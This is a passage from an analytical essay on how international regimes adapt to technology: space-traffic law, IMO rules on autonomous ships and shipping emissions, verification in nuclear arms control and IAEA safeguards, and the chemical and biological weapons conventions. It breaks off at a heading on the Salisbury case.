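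Satellites have since multiplied, with thousands in SpaceX's Starlink network alone, and software steers many of them. Article IX of the 1967 treaty requires "appropriate international consultations" before an activity that could cause harmful interference with other countries' operations in space. Matthew Ormsbee, who teaches law at the US Air Force Academy, writes in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (2025) that this assumes there is time to consult. He points out that Starlink satellites made tens of thousands of automatic avoidance manoeuvres in the first half of 2024. In 2021 China's space station had to move twice to avoid Starlink satellites. That year a Starlink satellite and one from the rival company OneWeb also came dangerously close to each other, prompting a dispute over how such systems should coordinate. The treaty also gives little guidance on who is at fault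 when two automated systems each make a reasonable move and collide.

Ormsbee's remedies are milder than this diagnosis suggests. He wants the United States to set rules for communication between automated systems, define harmful interference more precisely and enforce both through its launch and radio licences. He thinks a lasting solution will need a multilateral effort, but most of the early steps need no treaty amendment. Operators have already begun to work this way. In March 2021 NASA and SpaceX agreed that when their spacecraft come too close, the Starlink satellite will move and NASA's will hold its course. Consulting in advance on which spacecraft gives way can satisfy the purpose of Article IX even when the manoeuvre takes seconds. This supports Israel's argument, as long as the other large operators, including Chinese ones, reach similar agreements.

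The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional weapons. Anti-satellite tests by China in 2007 and Russia in 2021 scattered thousands of long-lived fragments. Ben Logan, a trainee barrister in Belfast, has called for a debris treaty that would ban such tests, require operators to remove satellites at the end of their lives and set out who pays for damage. Logan argues that voluntary guidelines cannot do this because nobody can enforce them, and he cites the High Seas Treaty as evidence that governments can still agree on how to manage a shared environment.

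Israel's second condition fails here. A state that wants to keep testing gains nothing from an agreed interpretation, and no principle in the treaty plainly forbids a test against one's own satellite. Informal efforts have failed too. Logan notes that Russia blocked consensus in a UN working group on space threats in 2023, and in April 2024 it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. A new treaty would need the consent of the same governments. Stasis still fairly describes space law for everyday traffic in orbit, but the committee's long silence on weapons looks more like deadlock.

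### Autonomous ships

The IMO's work on ships with little or no crew has moved slowly but with little dispute. Most of the organisation's rules assume there are people on board to keep a lookout, fight a fire or climb down to the cargo. In 2018 its members began reviewing their treaties to see which provisions would stop a crewless ship from operating. Britain's maritime agency worked on the resulting code for eight years, according to TheSeaNation's *Global cooperation brings breakthrough*. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026, to take effect on 1 July (IMO, 2026).

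The code applies to large cargo ships on international voyages, from remotely controlled ships with crew on board to fully autonomous ones. It sets goals and mostly leaves the choice of equipment to the designer, but an autonomous ship must be as safe as a conventional one. The code is voluntary for at least two years so that governments can test it before making it compulsory under SOLAS, where tacit acceptance would apply. Members expect binding rules by 2032, according to The News International's *First global rulebook for autonomous ships to arrive on July 1* (2026).

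Fourteen years from the first review to a binding rule is slow, and fast amendment procedures will save only the last year or two. But the trial period is a reasonable answer to the Collingridge dilemma, since members can correct the code while few ships depend on it. Meanwhile, countries can license crewless ships in their own waters, as Norway has done for a small electric container ship.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every ship to be in the charge of a qualified master and officers, but does not specify whether they can work from an office on shore. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* questions how well the code fits the law of the sea, noting that the Maritime Safety Committee is a technical body. The IMO cannot amend the convention by tacit acceptance, so governments will probably settle the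 question by interpretation, much as Israel would predict.

### The dispute over pricing ships' emissions

The IMO's climate rules for shipping ran into trouble at the adoption vote. Members agreed in 2023 to aim for net-zero emissions by or around 2050. The plan for getting there, the Net-Zero Framework, would amend the MARPOL annex on air pollution and make large ships pay for some of the greenhouse gases they emit.

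The framework sets two limits on how much greenhouse gas a ship's fuel may cause per unit of energy, counted from the fuel's production to its burning. Both limits tighten every year. Zaritsky and Patrick (2026) explain in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* that a ship that misses the stricter limit pays a fixed fee on the shortfall into a fund run by the IMO, and pays more if it also misses the looser one. Ships that beat both limits earn credits, which they can sell to ships that miss both. The fund rewards the cleanest ships and helps poorer countries with higher transport costs, though some researchers doubt that the fees will cover even the rewards.

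In April 2025 the United States walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that backed the plan. Sixty-three states still voted for the draft, but many abstained. Members were to adopt the final text that October, and it would enter into force by tacit acceptance in 2027, making 2028 the first year that counted. American officials lobbied against it all summer, and the October meeting in London was tense when it opened.

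The argument there soon turned to procedure, with the United States and Saudi Arabia proposing explicit rather than tacit acceptance, as Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* describes. MARPOL allows either, and LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025), from the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, gives the thresholds. Under tacit acceptance, a change fails if a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's tonnage, formally object, while under explicit acceptance it succeeds only if two-thirds of the parties, with half of the tonnage, formally accept.

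About the same share of governments can therefore stop a rule either way, but who has to act is different. The air pollution annex has a little over a hundred parties, so under tacit acceptance about 35 governments would have to object publicly in writing to block a rule. Under explicit acceptance about 70 would have to complete their own approval procedures for it to take effect, and any government that preferred not to annoy Washington could simply do nothing. The 1960 SOLAS amendments had failed this way. The delay would also have made the text unworkable, because its fixed dates assumed the sixteen-month wait. BIMCO thought some of the obligations might have fallen due before they were legally in force.

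Tacit acceptance allows a country to opt out, but the United States did not just do that, probably in part because MARPOL requires its parties to treat ships from countries outside the treaty no better than their own. American ships would have faced the rules in foreign ports, and foreign ships carrying American cargo would have paid the fee and passed much of it on. Zaritsky and Patrick put the cost at about $15 per American a year by 2030. They think Washington mainly objects to a tax that its own Treasury neither collects nor spends.

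Members never voted on which procedure to use. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to Bureau Veritas' *Marine environment protection committee*. Adopting the framework would have taken two-thirds of the parties voting. Although a vote to adjourn is not a vote against the framework, it seems unlikely that the framework would have won enough votes that week.

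The adjournment also delayed three minor changes to the same annex that members had bundled with the framework, including limits on air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic. BIMCO called them "hostage" amendments and expected them to go ahead at the next ordinary meeting. Members adopted them at that meeting in the spring of 2026, according to IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026), so the quick procedure still worked for changes that met little opposition.

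At that meeting, 59 states were willing to use the framework as the basis for further work, according to *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*, a readout by researchers at University College London. That was a majority of the nearly 100 delegations that spoke, but it would fall short of two-thirds in a vote unless many of the others abstained. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reported that the plan came through another round of talks in September largely intact.

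In November, the United States told a working group that it could accept rules starting in 2029 if they included no carbon tax or central fund, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026). Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that several delegations now argued that compulsory payments did not belong in the air pollution annex. If that view prevailed, supporters would need a separate treaty, which states would have to ratify, and could not use tacit acceptance. The IMO's lawyers had advised earlier that the annex could include such a scheme if its parties wanted it to.

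This objection is more than a tactic. States that joined a pollution treaty accepted quick amendments to technical rules, such as a limit on sulphur in fuel, and a worldwide fund financed by compulsory fees is very different. The ozone treaty's drafters avoided the problem by specifying exactly what the fast procedure could be used for. MARPOL's drafters made it available for whole annexes, which left members to argue over whether a measure as large as the fund could be adopted in the same way as an engine test. Supporters of the framework can fairly reply that MARPOL gives any government that feels caught off guard the right to object.

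The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and did not reconvene the adjourned session. The meeting ended with a three-page outline instead of a legal text, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). The outline replaces the two limits with a single one that would split in two at an unspecified date. It also lets shipowners invest in clean projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund, as Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains. Saudi Arabia and Iraq were among the countries behind that idea. A delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knew how it would work, and Tonga warned that the outline only postponed the main disputes.

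IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing the matter through could have made it harder to agree on the guidelines and checks that the rules will need (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The tonnage test gives his argument some force. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage, and The Maritime Executive reports that large flag states had joined the opposition. With a few more registries, these three could have defeated the framework by formally objecting after its adoption, so winning a vote might not have settled the matter. American officials had also threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from countries that supported the plan.

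Members will take up the new text in April 2027 and could adopt a version of it in October. Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030, two years later than the framework originally planned. Meanwhile, the European Union has charged large ships calling at its ports for their carbon emissions since 2024 and has limited the greenhouse gas intensity of their fuel since 2025. Shipowners want a single worldwide rule to replace such regional ones, and each postponement in London makes that harder.

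## Nuclear weapons: what inspectors could check, 1972 to 2026

For most of the Cold War, American and Soviet officials could not inspect each other's missiles in person, because Moscow would not admit foreign inspectors. When the two governments first agreed to limit their arsenals, they limited what they could count by satellite. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civilian nuclear programmes, and several proposals for an AI agency take it as their model. It did have inspectors on the ground, but until 1991 they looked almost entirely at material that governments had declared.

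### Counting silos from space

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. One restricted missile defences. The other, a five-year interim agreement, froze the number of underground silos and submarine launch tubes for long-range ballistic missiles. The United States kept its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The Americans could have up to 710 submarine tubes and the Soviets 950, provided they scrapped older launchers to make room for the extra ones.

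Both sides could check these limits with photographic satellites. A silo takes many months to dig and is hard to hide while open, and missile submarines are built at a few known shipyards. According to The Space Review, CIA director Richard Helms said that year that the photo satellite was the "primary means of verification for SALT".

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) gave satellites legal protection. Each side promised to rely on its own "national technical means of verification", meaning satellites, radars and similar equipment, and not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide things from them. The negotiators also tried to draft limits that satellites could check. The two sides agreed not to enlarge silos "significantly", which they took to mean by more than 10 to 15%. They made less progress on missiles on mobile land launchers, which a satellite can photograph one day and lose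 the next. The Americans wanted to ban these but gave up and issued a statement of their own instead. Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles, and no article limited the number of warheads.

### Several warheads in one silo

By 1972 the United States was already fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. The top stage of such a missile carries several warheads and adjusts its course slightly between releases, so that each warhead comes down on a different target, sometimes hundreds of kilometres from the others. The Minuteman III, which the Air Force began to deploy in 1970, had three warheads, and the Navy's Poseidon, from 1971, could carry ten, according to the Naval Submarine League.

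The American silos show how a limit on launchers let warheads multiply. In 1969 the 1,054 silos held 1,044 warheads, because ten missiles carried emergency radio transmitters instead. By the middle of 1975 the Air Force had replaced 550 of its single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, each of which added two warheads, bringing the total to 2,144. The number of silos had not changed, and satellite photographs taken in 1969 and 1975 would have looked much the same.

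The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in the early 1970s and deployed them from about 1975, on larger missiles that could carry four, six or eight warheads, and later ten. The table gives rounded estimates for missiles on land and at sea, but not bombers.

| | Launchers, end of 1972 | Warheads, end of 1972 | Launchers, end of 1979 | Warheads, end of 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,700 | 4,000 | 1,700 | 7,200 |
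| Soviet Union | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 6,000 |

These are outside estimates, and the Soviet ones are less certain. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, explain that even American intelligence did not know exactly how many warheads each Soviet missile carried, so they assumed either the most it could hold or the number that treaty rules assigned to it. The Pentagon published lower totals. For the start of 1979, it counted 9,200 American and 5,000 Soviet warheads, including those on bombers. In both sets of figures, warheads increased far faster than launchers.

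The extra warheads also made a surprise attack look more feasible. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be reasonably sure of destroying it. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything can hit only 50 silos, and has no missiles left against an opponent who still has 50. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can aim twice at all 100 silos using 67 missiles and keep 33 in reserve. Both countries still obey a limit of 100 launchers, but in a crisis each now has some reason to fire first. American fears of this kind dominated the debate over arms control in the late 1970s, although Pavel Podvig, a historian of the Soviet arsenal, argued in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the danger was much exaggerated. Submarines at sea would have survived any such attack.

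### Could they have banned multiple warheads?

Officials in Washington who opposed a ban on MIRVs said that nobody could check it. Once a missile had flown with several warheads, the other side could not be sure what was under its nose cone without opening it, and Soviet leaders would not have allowed that. A ban on flight tests would have been easier to check, because radars and ships could track missiles as they came down. American intelligence analysts concluded that they could probably monitor a test ban from outside Soviet territory, though many in the Pentagon doubted it.

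Michael Krepon wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that verification concerns were "hardly decisive" in the failure to ban MIRVs. A panel of advisers had told the Nixon administration that it could monitor a ban on tests. In Krepon's view, both governments wanted the weapons, the Americans because MIRVs were a cheap way to match the growing Soviet force and cover more targets. In an earlier essay for the Stimson Center, Krepon cites the memoir of Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, on the two sides' proposals. The United States proposed to ban deployment but wanted to keep producing and stockpiling MIRVs it had already tested. The Soviet Union, which had not finished testing, proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests. Smith remarked that a cynic might suspect the two sides of cooperating.

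Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". Krepon does not believe that Kissinger had failed to think them through, because opponents had spelled them out at length in Congress.

Krepon is probably right about the motives, since neither government made an offer that the other could have accepted. But what satellites could see still mattered a good deal. With MIRVs permitted, a launcher limit was the main restriction that both sides could check, and it rewarded packing more warheads into each launcher. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, called it a myth that the chance to control MIRVs had passed in 1970. The next agreement, SALT II, signed in 1979, partly supported his view. It counted every missile of a type that had ever been tested with MIRVs as carrying them, and capped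 the number of such missiles. The Senate never voted on the treaty, though both governments broadly kept to it until 1986.

### START's counting rules and inspections

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, took the same idea further. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The negotiators agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile instead of finding out how many each missile carried, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*. A Minuteman III counted as three and the largest Soviet missile as ten, however many warheads were on board. Each type's total was the number of missiles multiplied by the number assigned to that type, so the country with 100 three-warhead missiles in the example above would have been counted as having 300 warheads.

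START counted each missile as carrying an assigned number of warheads, so it let each side check that the other's missiles carried no more than that. Inspectors could pick a deployed missile, have the host country open the front end, and count the objects inside, which the hosts covered to protect design secrets. Both governments also had to broadcast the data from most flight tests unencrypted, which made it hard to secretly test a missile with more warheads than agreed. They exchanged lists of their forces and told each other about movements, and each side could check these reports using satellites and inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, satellites still supplied most of the information, and inspections confirmed it.

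A change in Soviet policy made this possible. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted foreign inspectors on Soviet bases, first in a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles. Counting warheads by hand required no new instrument and was as feasible in 1972 as in 1991. START entered into force in December 1994, after the Soviet Union's successor states had settled which of them it bound. The United States had about 12,300 warheads deployed on its missiles and bombers in 1990, and by the end of 2001 both it and Russia had come down to the treaty's limit of 6,000.

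In 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to cut to at most 2,200 warheads each, in a treaty with no means of verification. They were relying on START's inspections, which ended when that treaty expired on 5 December 2009, as the Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) pointed out while the replacement was still under negotiation.

The replacement, New START, was signed in April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with 800 launchers in total. It counted the warheads on board each missile instead of assigning a set number, though each bomber still counted as one, according to Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2021). By then both countries had taken warheads off many of their missiles, so the old rule would have overstated their forces. Each government had to report how many warheads were on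 each missile, and inspectors could pick a missile and check the report. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* called this a major improvement. The two sides exchanged totals every six months. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Arsenal Slowly Coming Down* reported that the American total fell from 1,800 deployed warheads in February 2011 to 1,737 a little over a year later. Both countries met the limits on time in February 2018.

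Actual warhead counts are more accurate than assigned ones, but they depend more on inspectors. Under START's rule, a government could have made a fair estimate of the other side's total from satellite pictures alone, by counting silos and multiplying by the number of warheads assigned to each missile. It could not do this under New START, because a silo might hold a missile with one warhead or several.

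### After New START

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the coronavirus and never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors back in, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. For its last three years, therefore, neither side could properly check whether the other was keeping to the limits.

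Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Trump administration declined and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When those six months were up, a source told Kommersant that no talks were taking place. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

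The immediate worry is that both countries could add warheads to their existing missiles. Most American land-based missiles now carry one warhead, although many could carry three, and Russian missiles also have spare room. Adding warheads would be quicker and cheaper than building missiles. Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, claimed in July that Washington had confirmed it was ready to do this and to convert some bombers back to nuclear use, according to *Гатилов*, Mamrov's (2026) report for Russian state television. Gatilov is not a neutral source, and he also said that the Americans had not yet talked about increasing their numbers. Without inspections, each government has to guess what the other is loading, much as in the 1970s.

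China has never accepted a limit on its nuclear forces. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) that it has about 600 warheads, with more in production. The United States and Russia each have stockpiles of more than 5,000, according to Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China therefore has little reason to accept equal limits, and the other two have little reason to offer it higher ones.

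The presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also set no timetable, and Vladimir Putin said it would not force anyone to comply, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. There were small signs of movement. Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual position that the other two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate, and Donald Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do.

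### Iraq and the limits of checking declarations

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. Under the standard agreement, which the agency's Board of Governors approved in 1971, a government declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors compare the operator's books with the material itself, weigh and measure samples, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. They aim to notice in time if a government diverts a "significant quantity", roughly what it would need for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

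Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. About twice a year, inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, checked the fuel for its reactors, and accounted for all of it. In 1990 the agency's head of safeguards was still praising Iraq's cooperation. In other buildings there, which were not on the inspectors' list, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991 inspectors chased and photographed a convoy of trucks while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. The trucks carried parts of calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with very large magnets. The Americans had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and then given them up as inefficient, so Western governments had paid them little attention. The inspectors uncovered a programme that had employed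 thousands of people at several undeclared sites. They later learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also planned to make a weapon from its declared reactor fuel before inspectors could find the fuel missing.

Iraq's declared fuel had passed every inspection, and the inspectors had not been negligent. Routine visits were confined to agreed points in declared facilities. But the agreement Iraq had signed gave the agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards applied to all nuclear material in the country, including material the government had failed to declare. It also allowed "special inspections" at other places if the ordinary ones were not enough. Governments on the board had not encouraged the agency to use either provision, partly because countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, had bargained hard for inspections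 that would not interfere with those industries.

### What the agency could do without a new treaty

The board began the reforms by rereading the existing agreements. In February 1992 it confirmed that the agency could carry out special inspections at undeclared sites and use intelligence from governments. It also changed a rule that had let governments wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived to describe a new plant. Governments are now asked for the design as soon as they decide to build.

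North Korea soon tested the agency's power to conduct special inspections. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed what looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two of them. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the board referred the matter to the Security Council. The agency had the legal power to demand access but could not force a government to grant it, and has rarely used that power since.

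Late in 1993 the agency's staff started a reform project called Programme 93+2 because they hoped to finish it in two years. The lawyers separated the proposed measures that existing agreements allowed from those that would require each state's consent. The board endorsed the first group in 1995. Inspectors could now make some visits unannounced, install cameras that transmit pictures, and use commercial satellite images and published research. They could also take environmental samples wherever they already had access.

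Environmental sampling probably made the most difference. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5%, and weapons material contains around 90%, so a single particle can show how highly the uranium was enriched. Plants that handle uranium gas shed such particles however carefully the staff clean. After Saddam Hussein held Western hostages at Tuwaitha as human shields, American laboratories reportedly found traces of Iraq's enrichment work on their clothes. In 2003 samples from Iran contained undeclared highly enriched uranium, which Iran attributed to second-hand centrifuges from abroad. In January 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7% at an Iranian plant that was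 supposed to stop at 60%.

### The Additional Protocol

The second group of measures went into the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997. A government that accepts it has to describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuge parts, and research that involves no nuclear material. The older agreement had mostly left these out, because the inspectors' job was to track nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit and take samples at places outside the declared plants with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site.

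Under the protocol, inspectors need a reason for a visit, such as a question about the declaration, and the host may protect commercial secrets. But the agency can look for what a state has left out of its declaration as well as check what the state has declared. For a state without the protocol, the agency concludes in its annual reports only that declared material has stayed in peaceful use. If a state has the protocol, and the agency has done the additional work and found nothing suspicious, it extends that conclusion to all of the state's nuclear material.

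Each government had to agree to the protocol separately, and many were slow to do so. Most of the European Union's members brought it into force together in 2004, and the United States, which had pushed for it, did so only in 2009. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force, a large number for a voluntary measure. The nuclear powers' versions are more limited because their weapons programmes are outside safeguards.

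Some important countries have not joined the Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil have long declined to sign, saying that the joint inspectorate they set up in 1991 to check each other's plants is enough. Egypt objects to accepting more obligations while Israel, which has nuclear weapons, remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran signed in 2003 but never ratified. Most of these governments are not suspected of hiding anything, but the agency has the least access in some of the countries where other governments most want it to have more. A rule that applied to every country automatically, like a shipping amendment, would have avoided this. The board had no procedure for imposing one, however, and it is hard to imagine governments granting it such an intrusive power.

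### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006, and again from 2016 under a deal with six powers that limited its enrichment. The United States left that deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, so inspectors could no longer visit the workshops where it made centrifuges. They continued to measure the uranium at its declared plants under the older safeguards agreement.

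On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American bombers struck its main enrichment sites on 22 June. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% just before the attacks began. If Iran enriched it further, this was enough for roughly ten bombs, at about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each.

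Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in early July, and the inspectors left. Some returned later that summer and visited plants that had not been hit, including the Bushehr power reactor. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections, but Iran dropped the agreement after European governments brought back UN sanctions, and inspectors did not get into the bombed sites. The agency reported in November that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the enriched uranium, which means that even with access, inspectors might not be able to reconstruct where all of it had been. The agency still could not verify the stockpile in February 2026, and at the end of that month the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 promised a dialogue on preventing proliferation but did not mention the war, as The Korea Times noted.

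Sampling and accountancy at the declared plants let the agency measure Iran's stockpile to the nearest hundred grams. That figure was out of date within weeks of the inspectors' departure, because satellites can photograph a tunnel entrance but cannot weigh the material inside, and better instruments would not have solved that problem. Iran's defenders argue that a government whose declared sites are bombed while it is under inspection has less reason to declare them, and other governments may draw the same conclusion. Those who ordered the attacks answer that inspections would not have stopped a country that close to a bomb.

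### Open Skies and the test-ban network

Members of the Open Skies Treaty took years to adapt its procedures to digital cameras. Signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, the treaty allowed its members, including the United States and Russia, to fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photograph it at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. All members could have copies of the pictures. The drafters had film in mind, so before switching to digital cameras, members had to agree by consensus on new ways to test them and certify that their resolution was no finer than the treaty allowed. Russia had a digital system ready for certification in 2014, while American crews were still using film several years later.

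By the time the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, a company could sell satellite pictures almost as sharp as those taken on the treaty's flights. American critics called the flights a waste of money, but European members without many satellites of their own disagreed. The United States left complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and Russia left in 2021 because the Americans had. Old cameras were not the main cause of the departures.

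The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a working monitoring network but is not in force. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1996, and it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. The treaty's preparatory commission has built about 300 of the planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The network monitors for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. It detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017, the first of which was probably smaller than a kiloton. Governments pay for the stations and use the data even though the ban does not bind them, because earthquake and tsunami centres want the readings too.

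Very small tests are harder to detect. A blast of a few tonnes in a deep cavity might not register on distant instruments, or might look like a minor tremor. The United States has accused China of resuming nuclear testing, and officials of the two countries have discussed the allegation quietly on the sidelines of other meetings this year, according to the Arms Control Association. For such disputes, the treaty provides for inspectors to search the site. The commission has trained people and run large exercises for this, but nobody can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force.

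## Chemical and biological weapons: two treaties compared, 1972 to 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened in 1993, extended the Geneva Protocol's ban on using gas and germ weapons to cover possessing them. They define what is banned in similar ways, and both definitions have worked well as science has advanced. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, lists of substances and a way of taking votes. Members of the biological treaty have argued on and off since the 1990s about whether to add them.

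### A ban defined by purpose

Article I of the biological convention forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes. The convention does not list any diseases. Article II of the chemical convention similarly counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the types and quantities must fit those purposes. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion, under which the ban depends on why someone holds a substance, whatever the substance is.

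Suppose a company invents a compound next year that kills insects and turns out to be very poisonous to people. The company can sell it as an insecticide without breaching the chemical convention. If an army fills shells with it, the shells are chemical weapons, even though the compound was unknown when governments signed the treaty. Quantity matters because it is evidence of purpose. A laboratory may need a tiny amount of a toxin to test an antidote, but not several hundred kilograms. A rule like this would have covered the gas released from cylinders in 1915, whether or not a cylinder counted as a projectile.

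The wording of Article I of the biological convention has lasted. Members agreed at their first review conference, in 1980, that it was broad enough to cover recent developments, and later conferences reached the same conclusion about genetic engineering, which barely existed in 1972.

A purpose is much harder to check than a substance, because an instrument can identify the chemical in a drum but not what its owner means to do with it. Governments also disagree about which purposes are legitimate. The chemical convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre with a knockout gas that killed more than 120 hostages. The convention's members argued about such drugs until December 2021, when a large majority voted, with Russia against, that spraying them was not consistent with law enforcement.

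The Soviet case shows that a broad ban can do little when nobody checks compliance. The Soviet Union ratified the biological convention in 1975 and was one of its three depositary governments. It then ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them in a supposedly civilian drug agency. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and officials blamed tainted meat. Other governments were suspicious, but under the convention they could only seek consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. They learned most of what they knew from defectors, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Rewording Article I would not have helped, because the programme plainly violated it as written.

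### Inspectors, lists and votes

The chemical convention entered into force in April 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors watched members destroy the 72,304 tonnes of weapons they had declared. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think* (Costanzi, 2023) reports that the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. The inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants, which have no weapons but could help to make them.

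Inspectors cannot visit every building that contains toxic chemicals, so the convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with hardly any use except as weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry also needs in smaller amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those it needs in larger amounts. The schedules determine what governments must declare and where inspectors look, but the ban is not limited to the chemicals on them.

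| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500 |
| Routine inspections | None | Weapons sites and chemical industry |
| Decisions on substance | Consensus, in practice | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds vote |
| Lists of substances | None | Three, with a quick procedure for changes |
| Standing scientific advice | None | A board of 25 experts |

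An ordinary amendment to the chemical convention passes only if no member votes against it, and every member that voted in favour must then ratify it. Changing one of the convention's lists is easier. A member proposes a change, the OPCW's director-general evaluates it, and the 41 members of the Executive Council recommend whether to adopt it. Their recommendation becomes final unless a member objects within 90 days. A single objection can delay the change but not veto it, because the full conference of members then decides at its next session. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the director-general announces it, whereas a member that objects to a shipping rule can opt out.

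### Salisbury and the first change to the lists

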